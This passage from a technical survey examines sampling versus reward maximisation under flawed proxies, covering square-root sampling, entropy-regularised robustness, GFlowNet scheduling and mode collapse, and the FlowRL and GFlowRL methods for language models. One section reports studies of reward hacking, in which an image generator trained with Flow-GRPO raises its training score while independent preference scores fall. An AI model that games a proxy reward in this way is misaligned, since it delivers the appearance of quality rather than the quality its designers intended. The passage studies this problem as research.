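At the minimum of Σ p_i/π_i, moving a little probability from one treatment to another leaves the sum unchanged to first order. The slope with respect to π_i is −p_i/π_i², so p_i/π_i² must be the same for every treatment, which means π_i is proportional to √p_i. The expected number of attempts is then (Σ √p_i)².

For beliefs of 0.9 and 0.1, the square roots are 0.949 and 0.316, so the best memoryless policy chooses the two options with probabilities 0.75 and 0.25. The table compares this policy with other strategies.

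| Strategy | Success at first attempt | Expected attempts | Expected attempts if the unlikely option is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the favourite | 90% | infinite | never succeeds |
| Proportional to belief | 82% | 2 | 10 |
| Square root of belief | 70% | 1.6 | 4 |
| Equal chances | 50% | 2 | 2 |
| Remember failures | 90% | 1.1 | 2 |

Among memoryless strategies, always choosing the favourite is the best for a single attempt but the worst for repeated attempts. Over repeated attempts, proportional sampling does no better than uniform sampling. When π_i = p_i, every term in the sum is 1, so the expected number of attempts equals the number of options. Suppose there are 1,000 options, and one is assigned probability 0.9 while the others share the remaining 0.1 equally. Proportional and uniform sampling both need 1,000 attempts on average, the square-root rule needs about 120, and a searcher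 who remembers failures needs 51.

Researchers in other fields have derived the same rule. *Optimal potentials for diffusive search strategies* (2016) calls it the square-root principle and describes it for a search for one hidden target with fixed sampling probabilities. *Scaling Neural Program Synthesis with Distribution-based Search* (2021), on searching for programs that meet a specification, adds that when there are infinitely many candidates and the sum of the square roots is infinite, every memoryless sampler has an infinite expected search time.

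*Probe Scheduling for Efficient Detection of Silent Failures* (2013) shows that proportional sampling minimises the largest value of p_i/π_i, whereas the square-root rule minimises the sum. With beliefs of 0.9 and 0.1, the two values are 1.2 and 0.4 under the square-root rule and both 1 under proportional sampling. Proportional sampling therefore suits someone who wants to limit how much any one possibility adds to the expected wait.

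Both rules apply to a searcher with no memory. Eysenbach and Levine admit this is a strong assumption, but consider it realistic where a failure gives no information about what would succeed. A language model that answers each request independently has no memory of failed attempts unless they are in its prompt. A laboratory, by contrast, keeps records, so it has no reason to test a failed molecule again.

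The rule also uses beliefs, and a proxy reward is not a belief. Since √p equals exp(½ log p), training with an entropy bonus produces the square-root policy if β is 1 and the reward is half the logarithm of the belief. A Boltzmann policy for reward R is therefore optimal for someone whose beliefs are proportional to exp(2R/β). If A's reward is 0.1 higher than B's, β = 0.1 corresponds to believing that A is 7.4 times as likely as B to be the right solution. The common language-model setting of β = 0.001 corresponds to odds of about 10⁸⁷ to 1, which no designer could justify for a gap of 0.1. Eysenbach and Levine acknowledge that their proof does not explain how to obtain the right reward. It shows that a policy trained with an entropy bonus is optimal for some set of beliefs, which may be very different from the designer's.

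### An adversary who changes the rewards

The 2019 paper's second result concerns an adversary who sees the policy and then alters the rewards to make it do as badly as possible. The adversary chooses any probability distribution q and changes the rewards to

R′(y) = R(y) − β log q(y).

Eysenbach and Levine prove that the lowest expected reward the adversary can force equals the original expected reward plus the entropy bonus. Maximising reward with an entropy bonus is therefore the same as maximising expected reward under the worst of these alterations.

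However, the logarithm of a probability is never positive, so these alterations never lower a reward. The adversary can keep A's reward at 1.0 only by choosing q(A) = 1, which makes the reward of every other candidate infinite. The result thus protects a policy against overlooking solutions that are better than the proxy indicates. It does not cover the case where A is worthless, and the paper lists this as an important caveat.

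With a KL penalty instead of an entropy bonus, the adversary can lower some rewards but must raise others. *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (2022) gives the worst alteration, which in the notation used here lowers the reward of y by

β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)).

For the four candidates with β = 0.1 and a uniform reference, the adversary sets every reward to 0.917, lowering A from 1.0 and raising B and C from 0.9 and D from 0.2. No other policy would then do better. But A's reward falls by only 0.083, when it would fall by 1.0 if A were worthless.

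A follow-up by Eysenbach and Levine (2021), *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, allows rewards to fall within a budget. For a single choice with regularisation strength β, the alterations covered by a budget of ε are those with

β log Σ exp((R(y) − R′(y))/β) ≤ ε.

No single reward can fall by more than ε under this condition. The lowest expected reward the adversary can force is the original expected reward plus the entropy bonus, minus ε. The next table applies this to the case where A is worthless and the other rewards are unchanged.

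| β | Budget needed | Guaranteed value | Actual value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.744 | 0.438 | 0.527 |
| 0.1 | 1.000 | 0.055 | 0.381 |
| 0.01 | 1.000 | under 0.00001 | 0.0001 |

The guarantee now covers the error, but it gives little protection unless β is large. The 2021 paper's theory and experiments likewise showed robustness only with relatively large entropy bonuses. The paper also warns that the alterations it covers differ from those in most work on robust control, so the guarantee may not extend to the more common ones.

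One experiment measured performance under the worst altered reward on four simulated control tasks. Policies trained with an entropy bonus did well, while those trained with ordinary reinforcement learning did not. This is weak evidence that spreading samples protects against a flawed proxy, because the test directly rewarded randomness. The worst altered reward was R − log π, whose average is the expected reward plus the policy's entropy.

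The physical simulations are more informative, although they tested changes in the environment rather than errors in the reward. In one, a robot learned to put a peg into a hole. The policy from ordinary training always took the same route, while the policy trained with an entropy bonus took many. Eysenbach and Levine then searched for the most damaging way to move the hole. When they moved it by 1.5 or 2 centimetres, only the policy with many routes still succeeded. With larger shifts, both failed.

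A policy is more robust if the designer can list the proxy's possible errors. One test with five options and five possible reward functions used a new reward, built so that training with an entropy bonus would guard against all five. The resulting policy got 91% of the best possible worst-case reward, compared with 60% for choosing uniformly at random. Most of the protection came from how the policy spread its choices, which depended on building the designer's uncertainty into the reward.

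### Scheduling with a proxy that ignores delays

*Robust Scheduling with GFlowNets* (Zhang, Rainone and colleagues, 2023) provides the most direct test of whether sampling protects against a flawed proxy. The task is to divide a program's operations among four identical processors and choose the order in which each processor runs them. Some operations need the results of others, so they cannot all run at once. The goal is a high speedup, which is the running time on one processor divided by the running time on four and cannot exceed 4.

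The proxy is a quick estimate of the running time. It assumes that the length of each operation is known exactly and that data moves between processors instantly. The second assumption makes schedules with many transfers look faster than they are.

The GFlowNet builds a schedule one operation at a time. Zhang and colleagues first intended it to sample schedules in proportion to their speedup, but good schedules were so rare that this needed far too many samples. They instead sampled in proportion to exp(speedup/0.005), a Boltzmann distribution with β = 0.005. At that value, a speedup advantage of 0.01 makes a schedule 7.4 times as likely, and an advantage of 0.1 makes it nearly 500 million times as likely. Any variety has to come from the many schedules that the proxy scores almost equally.

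The procedure generated 1,000 schedules, kept the 100 with the highest proxy scores, tested those on the target and used the best. The comparison included three other methods:

- list scheduling, a standard rule that gives priority to the longest chain of dependent operations and produces a single schedule;
- a genetic algorithm, which supplied the 100 best schedules from its final population;
- PPO, which supplied the best 100 of 1,000 samples, like the GFlowNet.

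The three targets were simulations, not real hardware. One used different operation times from the proxy. The other two added delays for moving data, mainly from limited bandwidth in one and from a long start-up time for each transfer in the other. Among schedules with high proxy scores, speedups on the target differed by up to a factor of two, so testing them there could show which were faster.

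The first experiment used one real program with about 78 operations. The last column measures how differently the schedules in a batch order their operations.

| Method | Proxy speedup | Wrong operation times | Limited bandwidth | Slow transfer start | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| List scheduling | 3.23 | 2.75 | 1.02 | 1.74 | 0 |
| Genetic algorithm | 3.22 | 2.86 | 1.29 | 1.80 | 55.9 |
| PPO | 3.28 | 3.07 | 1.38 | 1.87 | 85.1 |
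| GFlowNet | 3.21 | 3.05 | 1.78 | 2.11 | 94.8 |

The GFlowNet had the lowest speedup on the proxy but the highest on both targets with transfer delays. With wrong operation times, it did about as well as PPO. This pattern makes sense if errors in operation times affect most schedules about equally, while transfer delays penalise some schedules much more than others.

PPO's results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.49 on the bandwidth target compared with 0.03 for the GFlowNet. Some PPO runs found fast schedules and others did not. The GFlowNet's clearest advantage in this experiment was therefore its reliability.

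A second experiment used eight real programs to train the methods that learn, then tested all four methods on four other programs of about a dozen to 128 operations each.

| Method | Proxy speedup | Wrong operation times | Limited bandwidth | Slow transfer start | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| List scheduling | 2.74 | 2.51 | 0.89 | 1.43 | 0 |
| Genetic algorithm | 2.59 | 2.46 | 1.55 | 1.80 | 52.3 |
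| PPO | 2.41 | 2.28 | 0.91 | 1.43 | 53.1 |
| GFlowNet | 2.71 | 2.71 | 1.73 | 1.95 | 88.0 |

List scheduling had the best proxy score, but with limited bandwidth its schedules ran more slowly on four processors than the same programs would have run on one. The GFlowNet's schedules were the fastest on all three targets. PPO's training did not converge. Its batches were at least as varied as the genetic algorithm's but slower on every target, and by another measure, based on when each operation starts, they were even more varied than the GFlowNet's. Zhang and colleagues conclude that variety alone is not enough, because otherwise a policy that built schedules at random would do well.

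These results support testing a varied batch of high-scoring candidates, but they do not isolate the effect of sampling in proportion to reward. PPO trained with a much flatter reward and an entropy bonus that shrank over time, so its target distribution differed from the GFlowNet's. The researchers also did not try a better proxy. They modelled transfer delays with a simple formula when they built the targets, and a designer who knew about the delays could have included it in the proxy.

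### Reward hacking in image generation

Image generators also learn from imperfect scores, and many different pictures can satisfy the same prompt. In *TMPO* (May 2026), Li, Zhu and colleagues blame reward hacking in these models on reward maximisation and propose matching a distribution instead.

The method generates 27 pictures for each prompt, scores them, and uses a Boltzmann distribution to compute a target share for each. It then raises the probability of pictures whose share under the policy is below target. By the end of training, a picture that scores 1 has a target share e² ≈ 7.4 times that of a picture that scores 0. This is a mild preference compared with those targeted in most language-model training.

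The method trains on pictures sampled from the policy itself, so its average update is approximately a policy gradient that lowers the reverse KL, as in the equivalences between GFlowNets and reinforcement learning. The paper, however, presents the method as having the mode-covering property of forward KL. If the policy has stopped producing a kind of picture, it gets no update from pictures of that kind.

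To test whether the method reduces reward hacking, we need measures other than the training reward. Li and colleagues trained the image generator FLUX.1-dev on one score at a time and evaluated it with several others. One experiment rewarded pictures for containing the right objects in the right arrangement, and another rewarded them for displaying a given text accurately. Li and colleagues then scored the pictures with HPS-v2.1, ImageReward and PickScore, three models that predict human preferences and were not used for training in either experiment. Flow-GRPO, the main comparison, adapts GRPO to image generation. The last column shows how much the pictures for the same prompt differ.

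| Training reward | Model | Score on training reward | HPS-v2.1 | ImageReward | PickScore | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | Before training | 0.647 | 0.301 | 1.099 | 22.30 | 0.211 |
| Objects | Flow-GRPO | 0.943 | 0.285 | 1.078 | 22.10 | 0.201 |
| Objects | TMPO | 0.949 | 0.306 | 1.159 | 22.90 | 0.247 |
| Text | Before training | 0.591 | 0.292 | 1.121 | 21.97 | 0.215 |
| Text | Flow-GRPO | 0.940 | 0.291 | 1.100 | 21.37 | 0.208 |
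| Text | TMPO | 0.935 | 0.310 | 1.111 | 22.31 | 0.241 |

Flow-GRPO raised the training reward while all three preference scores fell below the original model's, which is a typical sign of reward hacking. TMPO raised the training reward by about as much, and five of its six preference scores rose. This is the paper's best evidence, because the preference models measure something different from the training reward.

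Variety alone does not produce the gain. GARDO, another method in the comparison, still maximises reward but favours varied pictures. When trained on objects, it reached a variety score of 0.238, close to TMPO's, but all three of its preference scores were slightly lower than before training.

The remaining comparisons use metrics that are less independent of the training reward. When PickScore was the reward, both methods also raised the other two preference scores by a lot. Flow-GRPO scored slightly higher than TMPO on HPS-v2.1 (0.377 to 0.373) and slightly lower on ImageReward (1.600 to 1.610). All three scoring models learned from people's choices between pictures, so they may make similar mistakes. In a further experiment, the reward combined all three scores. The paper cites the results of that experiment as evidence of transfer to "unseen preference metrics", but the model had trained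 on all three.

No people rated the pictures in any of these experiments, so the evidence that TMPO overfits less to a narrow score comes from other automatic scores. Li and colleagues note that the quality of the reward model limits the quality of the target distribution.

### Errors that every high scorer shares

Testing a batch helps only if some of its members are good. Suppose each candidate has a 50% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that all five candidates in a batch fail is 0.5⁵, or about 3.1%. Now suppose the proxy has a 20% chance of containing a flaw that makes every high scorer worthless, and that otherwise each candidate has an independent 37.5% chance of failing. A single candidate still has a 50% chance of failing, but larger batches help much less.

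| Candidates tested | All fail, independent flaws | All fail, possible shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 20.6% |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 20.0% |

No amount of sampling among high scorers can bring the last column below 20%. For example, the GFlowNet's molecules with an impossibly high logP could differ in structure and still all be useless as drugs.

Variety protects against a flaw only if the candidates differ in the feature that the proxy gets wrong. A language model can phrase the same false statement in a hundred ways, and a measure of variety based on wording would count these as varied. In the scheduling experiments, the candidates had to differ in how much data they moved between processors. If every schedule with a high proxy score had relied on the same slow transfers, none of the 100 candidates would have run fast.

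The test must also not share the proxy's flaw, as a second reward model trained on the same data might. If the test is independent, a batch in which every sample fails at least shows the designers that the proxy is wrong, so they can correct it.

### Extreme errors and rare harmful outputs

Heavy-tailed errors make the very top scorers unreliable for a maximising search, and they also affect samplers. Suppose the proxy scores are pure error and exceed t with probability 1/t³, for any t above 1. The highest score is typically about 100 among a million candidates and about 1,000 among a billion. The table shows roughly how often different samplers would produce the highest-scoring candidate.

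| Sampler | One million candidates | One billion candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional to reward | 0.007% | 0.00007% |
| Proportional to the tenth power of reward | most draws | most draws |
| Boltzmann, β = 10 | 2% | practically all draws |
| Boltzmann, β = 1 | practically all draws | practically all draws |

Plain proportional sampling limits the effect of these errors because a score ten times as high brings only ten times as many draws. With a Boltzmann sampler the increase is exponential, so the largest error eventually dominates as the number of candidates grows, and a larger β only delays this. But in large search spaces, plain proportional sampling lets the many mediocre candidates crowd out the good ones, which is why most of the experiments used high powers of the reward or a small β.

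Samplers that never rule anything out have a different problem, because they sometimes produce harmful candidates that the proxy correctly scores as poor. If a harmful output has probability p, it appears at least once in n independent draws with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026), a study of how often language models reproduce text from their training data, uses this formula to calculate how many samples are needed to see a rare output. A 95% chance of seeing an output with probability p requires about 3/p samples. An output with a probability of one in a million will probably appear within three million samples, which a popular chatbot could reach quickly. One with a probability of 10⁻²¹ would need about 3 × 10²¹ samples, so a nonzero probability is not always a practical danger.

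In the example with four candidates, the Boltzmann policy with β = 0.1 produces D about once in 5,200 draws, and D has a 95% chance of appearing within about 15,500. Lowering β to 0.01 practically eliminates D but leaves almost nothing except A, which may be worthless. Designers can avoid this trade-off for harmful outputs they recognise in advance by giving them zero probability, as with the curse words in the earlier chatbot example.

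When people cannot recognise a harm in advance, where they test the samples matters. Testing a bad schedule in a simulator wastes only some computing time. The doctor in the repeated-attempts example tests treatments on the patient, so a dangerous one does harm before anyone learns it was the wrong choice.

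## Whether trained samplers reach the distribution they aim at

A GFlowNet samples in proportion to reward if its balance conditions hold on every route to every object. In practice, training stops with some error left and most routes untried, so a trained GFlowNet can collapse onto a few modes even though a perfectly trained one would sample from all of them.

### Modes that training never visits

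A network trained on its own samples can miss a mode almost entirely and still have an average loss near zero. In the earlier example with two tiles, the objects RR, RB and BB have rewards of 3, 2 and 5, so BB should make up half of the samples. Suppose the network has almost stopped adding a second blue tile. It produces RR in 60% of samples, RB in 40% and BB once in five million, and its estimate of the partition function Z is 5, the total reward of RR and RB. The trajectory-balance loss is then almost zero on the routes to RR and RB. On the route to BB it is (log 0.0000002)² ≈ 238, but the network takes that route so rarely that it adds only 0.00005 to the average loss.

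Malek, Laajil and colleagues demonstrate the problem in *Loss-Guided Auxiliary Agents for Overcoming Mode Collapse in GFlowNets* (2026) on a chain of 100 positions, where the network can stop or move on at each one. The first and last positions have a reward of 101 and the other 98 have a reward of 1, so a correct sampler stops at the first position 101/300 = 34% of the time. A network that starts by choosing each action half the time has less than one chance in 10²⁹ of reaching the far end. Until it gets there, it can balance everything it has seen by stopping at the first position 101/199 = 51% of the time. Training gradually extended the network's reach along the chain, but the network found the far end only after about 190,000 samples.

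The usual remedy is to replace a few of the policy's actions with random ones. *Avoid What You Know* (Dall'Antonia, da Silva and colleagues, 2026) points out that this may not help a policy that has nearly collapsed, because random actions are also unlikely to lead to a distant mode. Suppose reaching a mode takes ten specific actions in a row, the policy no longer chooses any of them, each step offers ten actions, and 5% of actions are random. Each required action then has a probability of 0.5%, and all ten together have a probability of about 10⁻²³.

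### Searching for errors with a second sampler

Malek and colleagues train a second GFlowNet to find routes that the main one gets wrong. Its reward for a route is the original reward plus λ times the main GFlowNet's loss on that route, where λ is an adjustable weight. The main GFlowNet then trains on samples from both GFlowNets. In the tile example with λ = 1, the second GFlowNet's reward for BB would be 5 + 238 = 243, while its rewards for RR and RB would stay at about 3 and 2. The second GFlowNet still has to sample BB before it can learn that BB's reward is so high.

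The researchers compared their method with training on the main network's own samples, and with an earlier method whose second sampler looks for unfamiliar states. They used grids like those in the 2021 experiments, with a peak near each corner. The table gives their results as total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions' probabilities. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. The conversion assumes the published errors are averages over grid cells.

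| Grid | Corners | Own samples only | Novelty-seeking second sampler | Loss-guided second sampler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32 | 4 | 0.75 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 128 × 128 | 4 | 0.75 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 | 16 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 8 × 8 × 8 × 8 | 16 | 0.85 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| 16 × 16 × 16 × 16 | 16 | 0.94 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

A sampler that covers only one of four equal corners has a distance of 0.75 from the target, and one that covers only one of 16 has a distance of 0.94. Ordinary training therefore apparently got stuck in a single corner on most of these grids. Adding a second sampler of either kind nearly solved the problem.

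Using the loss as a guide made a larger difference on strings in which 0s and 1s had to pair up like opening and closing brackets. At length 40, the loss-guided method produced 7,746 different valid strings, the novelty-seeking one 102 and ordinary training 89. At length 24, the loss-guided method and ordinary training probably both worked. Ordinary training produced 15,309 valid strings and the loss-guided method 7,770, but the researchers probably scored them on different numbers of samples, since a perfect sampler would find about 15,400 different strings in 16,000 draws and about 7,850 in 8,000.

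The method helped little in learning Bayesian networks, which are graphs of how variables depend on one another. With 13 variables, its graphs averaged 63.0 edge errors, compared with 64.2 for ordinary training, a difference well within the noise.

Dall'Antonia, da Silva and colleagues' method, Adaptive Complementary Exploration (ACE), gives the second sampler a more direct target. ACE estimates how much flow the main network sends to each object, which is Z times the object's probability. If this is below a set fraction of the object's reward, the second sampler learns to produce the object in proportion to its reward, or to a power of it. Otherwise it learns to avoid the object. In the tile example, it would learn to produce only BB. Its partition function would be 5, the same as the main network's, so ACE would give the two samplers equal weight in the main network's training. Once the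 main network samples correctly, no object is below the threshold, and the second sampler's weight falls to zero.

Dall'Antonia and colleagues also prove that if both samplers have collapsed onto the same objects, the average update pushes the second sampler towards other objects. However, the push is proportional to how fast the probability of those other objects can change. With the usual way of turning a network's outputs into probabilities, that rate is close to zero when the probability is close to zero, so the result doesn't guarantee a quick escape.

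### Correcting errors and avoiding them

In October 2026, Dall'Antonia, Csillag and Mesquita (2026), in *Rethinking GFlowNet Training*, examined what happens when a network can lower its average loss by changing which routes it samples. If L is the loss on a route and Q is the network's probability of taking it, the full gradient of the average loss is

E[gradient of L] + E[L × gradient of log Q].

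The first term reduces the errors on the sampled routes. Descending along the second term makes high-loss routes rarer, which also lowers the average loss but without correcting the errors. In the tile example, if BB fell from one sample in five million to one in fifty million, the loss on its route would rise from 238 to 314, but its contribution to the average would fall from 0.00005 to 0.000006.

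Standard GFlowNet training uses only the first term, so it does not steer away from errors in this way. The researchers wanted the second term to steer towards errors instead. Reversing its sign for every route would make all high-loss routes more common, including those the network already takes too often, and training could then settle on a wrong distribution. Their method, Negative Reinforce Dynamics (NRD), therefore reverses the sign only for routes the network takes too rarely and drops the term for the rest. It needs no second sampler.

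When the target was two concentric rings, NRD ended at a total variation distance of 0.110 from it, compared with 0.639 for ordinary trajectory balance. A second experiment counted the different short proteins each method found that a classifier rated at least 95% likely to kill microbes. The geometric means over four runs were 11,637 for NRD, 2,674 for ACE and 111 for ordinary training.

These averages make the comparison with ACE look clearer than it is. ACE found more proteins than NRD in one of the four runs, and on some other sequence tasks, methods with a second sampler found objects with higher rewards. Those methods also had half as many training rounds in the protein experiment, because the budget counted updates to both samplers. The classifier is a proxy, so the counts measure how widely a method searched. Nobody knows how many of the proteins work.

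Dall'Antonia and colleagues prove that NRD converges to the right distribution in a simplified model that uses exact averages over all routes. Real training has to estimate those averages from samples. In the tile example, NRD would strongly reinforce the route to BB, but only when a sample took that route, which would happen about once in five million samples.

### Measures that a wrong sampler can pass

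A low training loss does not show that a sampler matches its target distribution, since the network in the tile example has almost no loss and misses half of the target. The average reward of the samples is also unreliable. Shen, Bengio and colleagues reported in *Towards Understanding and Improving GFlowNet Training* (2023) that trained GFlowNets produced low-reward objects too often. They used search spaces small enough to list, so they could calculate the average reward under the target distribution. The samplers' average reward started well below that value and approached it slowly or never reached it, even after tens of thousands of training rounds.

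A sampler is wrong if its average reward is below the target distribution's, but it can also be wrong when its average is high enough. In the tile example, a correct sampler averages a reward of 3.8, while one that always produces BB averages 5. One published "accuracy" measure divides a sampler's average reward by the target's and caps the result at 100%, so the sampler that always produces BB would score 100%.

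da Silva, Alves and colleagues (2025), in *When Do GFlowNets Learn the Right Distribution?*, found the same problem in experiments. They tested two GFlowNet variants without the usual requirement that the flow into each finished object equal its reward, and proved that these variants can meet their training objective while sampling the wrong distribution. Both variants scored 100% on this accuracy measure in every task where the researchers tried them. An ordinary GFlowNet scored 94% on one task and 81% on another, although it matched the target better. The variants also did better on two other popular measures, the number of high-reward objects found during training and the average reward of the best 100.

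Some studies instead use rank correlation to check whether objects with higher rewards have higher probabilities. Shen and colleagues note that this correlation is perfect whenever probability always rises with reward, even if it rises too slowly. The check would miss the error in the 2021 molecule experiment, where the GFlowNet sampled roughly in proportion to the sixth power of the reward instead of the tenth.

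Shen and colleagues proposed comparing the whole distribution of rewards among the samples with the distribution expected under the target. This detects a sampler that produces too many low-reward objects, but not one that always produces the same one of a thousand molecules with equal rewards.

The measure that da Silva and colleagues propose, Flow Consistency in Subgraphs, compares probabilities directly. It involves four steps:

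1. Choose a small random group of objects.
2. Calculate each object's reward and the probability that the sampler produces it.
3. Rescale the rewards to add up to one within the group, do the same for the probabilities, and find the total variation distance between them.
4. Repeat for many groups and average the distances.

Rescaling removes the need to know the partition function. For the network that misses BB, the distance is 0 for the pair RR and RB, 0.625 for RR and BB, and 0.714 for RB and BB, an average of 0.45. In tests on small problems, the measure correlated with the true total variation distance at 0.99 for sets and 0.90 for sequences, and took up to a thousand times less time to compute.

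The measure is zero only for a correct sampler, provided every possible group has some chance of being chosen. In practice, da Silva and colleagues take the groups from batches of objects generated by a fixed policy. If that policy also missed BB, it could supply only the pair RR and RB, and the measured error would be zero. Checking for missing modes therefore requires objects from a source other than the sampler under test.

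Some errors remain even with better exploration. Da Silva and colleagues show that the neural networks often used to build graphs cannot distinguish certain actions and so must give them equal probability. In four test cases, two such actions led to graphs with rewards of 0.1 and 0.9. The network sampled each action half the time, however long it trained. Giving it information about the graph each action would produce solved the problem.

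### FlowRL

Language models can produce far more texts than any training run could sample, so an unseen mode is even easier to miss. FlowRL, which Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *FlowRL*, introduced in September 2025, adapts trajectory balance to mathematics and code. For an answer y with L tokens, its loss is

(log Z + (1/L) log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − 15 r̂(y))².

Here r̂ is the answer's reward after subtracting its group's average and then dividing by the group's standard deviation. A small neural network learns to predict log Z from the prompt. The factor of 15 corresponds to a regularisation strength of β = 1/15 for these rescaled rewards.

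Zhu and colleagues divide each answer's log-probability by its length, because answers can run to 8,000 tokens and the gradients would otherwise explode. They also use importance sampling, which weights each answer by how much its probability has changed since the model generated it, because training makes several updates from each batch.

Researchers tested FlowRL on six sets of mathematics problems and several coding benchmarks. The mathematics columns give average accuracy for models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. The researchers ran the programming tests LiveCodeBench and Codeforces on a different model with 7 billion parameters.

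| Method | Mathematics, 7B | Mathematics, 32B | LiveCodeBench, one attempt | LiveCodeBench, pass@16 | Codeforces rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.0 | 22.7 | 30.7 | 49.5 | 887 |
| PPO | 32.0 | 43.3 | 35.1 | 54.5 | 1,403 |
| GRPO | 32.5 | 38.3 | 32.8 | 52.3 | 1,314 |
| FlowRL | 35.6 | 48.4 | 37.4 | 56.3 | 1,549 |

FlowRL had the best result in every column, though not on every mathematics test. On problems from the 2023 American Mathematics Competitions, the smaller model scored 54.5% when trained with FlowRL and 64.5% with GRPO. Zhu and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini rate how varied the answers to competition problems were, and FlowRL's score was nearly twice that of the next best method. They attribute FlowRL's gains to matching the reward distribution, which encourages the model to explore more kinds of solution.

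### Replacing the partition function with noise

In July 2026, a Microsoft team that included two of FlowRL's authors tested this explanation in *GFlowRL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues). They replaced the learned value of log Z with random numbers that had a similar mean (0.5) and standard deviation (1). If the learned partition function had been guiding the model towards the right distribution, accuracy should have fallen. Instead, average accuracy in mathematics was 36.19% with the random numbers and 35.61% with the learned function.

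This is good evidence that the learned function contributed almost nothing. It doesn't show that noise is better, because a difference of 0.6 in the average means little when noise raised accuracy by 8 points on one test and lowered it by 5 on another.

Liu and colleagues argue that the network for Z starts from random values and gets only a few hundred updates. The size of the terms in FlowRL's loss suggests another reason. If half of the answers in a group are correct, r̂ is 1 for the correct ones and −1 for the others, so the reward term is 15 or −15. The learned log Z is usually between −1.5 and 2.5. The remaining term is the average change in log-probability per token, which starts at zero and is usually small. The reward term is therefore much larger than the others, and the update raises or lowers each answer's probability roughly in proportion to r̂. GRPO uses the same rescaled reward,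 so the two methods' updates point in nearly the same direction.

The learned function also made training unstable. In the public log of a FlowRL run, Liu and colleagues found that the size of the gradient exceeded a million in 55 of 421 steps. With GRPO, the gradient size averaged 0.24.

### Estimating the partition function from each group

Liu and colleagues' own method, GFlowRL, needs no network for Z. If a policy has reached its target, the quantity

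R(y)/β + log π_ref(y) − log π(y)

equals log Z for every answer. GFlowRL averages it over the answers in a group and uses the result in place of the learned value.

In the example with four candidates, β = 0.1 and a uniform reference, the target gives A a probability of 0.576 and B 0.212. The quantity is the reward divided by β, plus the log reference probability, minus the log policy probability. When the policy matches the target, this is 10 − 1.386 + 0.552 = 9.17 for A and 9 − 1.386 + 1.551 = 9.17 for B, and both equal log Z. When the policy is uniform, it is 10 for A, 9 for B and C, and 2 for D. The average is then 7.5, which is below log Z by 1.67, the reverse KL divergence from the uniform policy to the target. The average is therefore an accurate estimate of log Z only once training has succeeded.

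Before that, the average mainly provides a baseline. While the policy is close to the reference, the two log-probabilities nearly cancel, so subtracting the average compares each reward with the group's mean, much as GRPO does. Liu and colleagues note this similarity. GFlowRL also limits how much any one answer's error can affect the update, with different limits for positive and negative errors.

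On the same mathematics tests and with the same 7-billion-parameter model, GFlowRL averaged 40.9% accuracy, compared with 35.6% for FlowRL and 32.5% for GRPO. On LiveCodeBench it scored 38.6% with one attempt and 58.1% with 16, and its Codeforces rating was 1,646. A 14-billion-parameter version was rated 2,048, which is 144 points above FlowRL at that size.

The researchers also trained two larger models that use only part of their network for each token. FlowRL did not converge on either. On the 30-billion-parameter model, GFlowRL raised average mathematics accuracy from 74.5% to 78.3%, and GRPO raised it to 75.8%. On the 235-billion-parameter model, GFlowRL raised it from 81.3% to 83.4% in 30 training steps, and GRPO raised it to 82.4% in 100.

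### Where the gains came from

Much of the improvement seems to come from parts of the two methods that stabilise training. Removing importance sampling lowered FlowRL's accuracy on the 7-billion-parameter model from 35.6% to 26.7%, well below GRPO's. Removing GFlowRL's limits on large errors lowered its accuracy from 40.9% to 37.0%, so the limits account for 3.9 points of its 5.3-point lead over FlowRL.

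Liu and colleagues also tried a loss that enforces distribution matching more directly. It penalises differences between the values of log Z implied by different answers, which the balance condition requires to be equal. Training with this loss barely improved on the untrained model. The choice of baseline also matters, since in the study of moral reasoning discussed earlier, FlowRL beat GRPO but lost to DAPO, another reward-maximising method.

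FlowRL's lead on LiveCodeBench shrank when models had more attempts at each problem, whereas it should have grown if it came from variety. The lead over GRPO fell from 4.7 points with one attempt to 4.0 with 16, and the lead over PPO fell from 2.3 to 1.8.

The diversity scores favour distribution matching more clearly. A language model rated the diversity of each method's answers from 1 to 5, giving PPO 1.15, GRPO 1.21, FlowRL 2.64 and GFlowRL 3.93. But the FlowRL models solved fewer than a quarter of the competition problems on which Zhu and colleagues measured diversity, so FlowRL's scores mostly reflect variety among wrong answers. In the HypoSpace experiments described earlier, where a program counted the valid solutions, FlowRL found fewer valid solutions than GRPO on two of the three tasks.

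### Accuracy and the division between correct answers

With right-or-wrong rewards, accuracy equals average reward, so it has the weakness that da Silva and colleagues identified. A model that always gives the same correct answer scores 100% accuracy, as does one that samples all the correct answers in the target proportions.

The division by length also changes the target, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. At their optimum, the probability of an answer with L tokens is

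π(y) = π_ref(y) exp(L × (R(y)/β − log Z)),

where log Z is now whatever value makes the probabilities add up to one. For answers of 1,000 tokens, this has the same effect as making β a thousand times smaller. As in ordinary KL-regularised training with a small β, the target is then much like the reference model with its wrong answers removed.

When correct answers differ in length, the target no longer keeps their original proportions. Suppose the reference model gives two correct answers a probability of 25% each and wrong answers the remaining 50%. If one correct answer has 1,000 tokens and the other 2,000, the formula gives the shorter one 39% and the longer one 61%, although their rewards are equal. Liu and colleagues consider this distortion mild, because answers to the same problem usually have similar lengths.

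A more direct test used an artificial target with three separate clusters in 100 dimensions. After 500 training steps, FlowRL's samples were spread almost evenly rather than grouped in the three clusters. The version with random noise behaved nearly the same way. Liu and colleagues regard this as a realistic test because training a language model usually takes a similar number of steps.

Researchers could run a similar check on language models with little computation. A model can generate a text by only one route, so the text's probability is the product of its token probabilities. The trained model should produce two correct answers of the same length in the same ratio as the reference model does. Taking the answers from several different models would also reveal correct solutions that the trained model has stopped producing.
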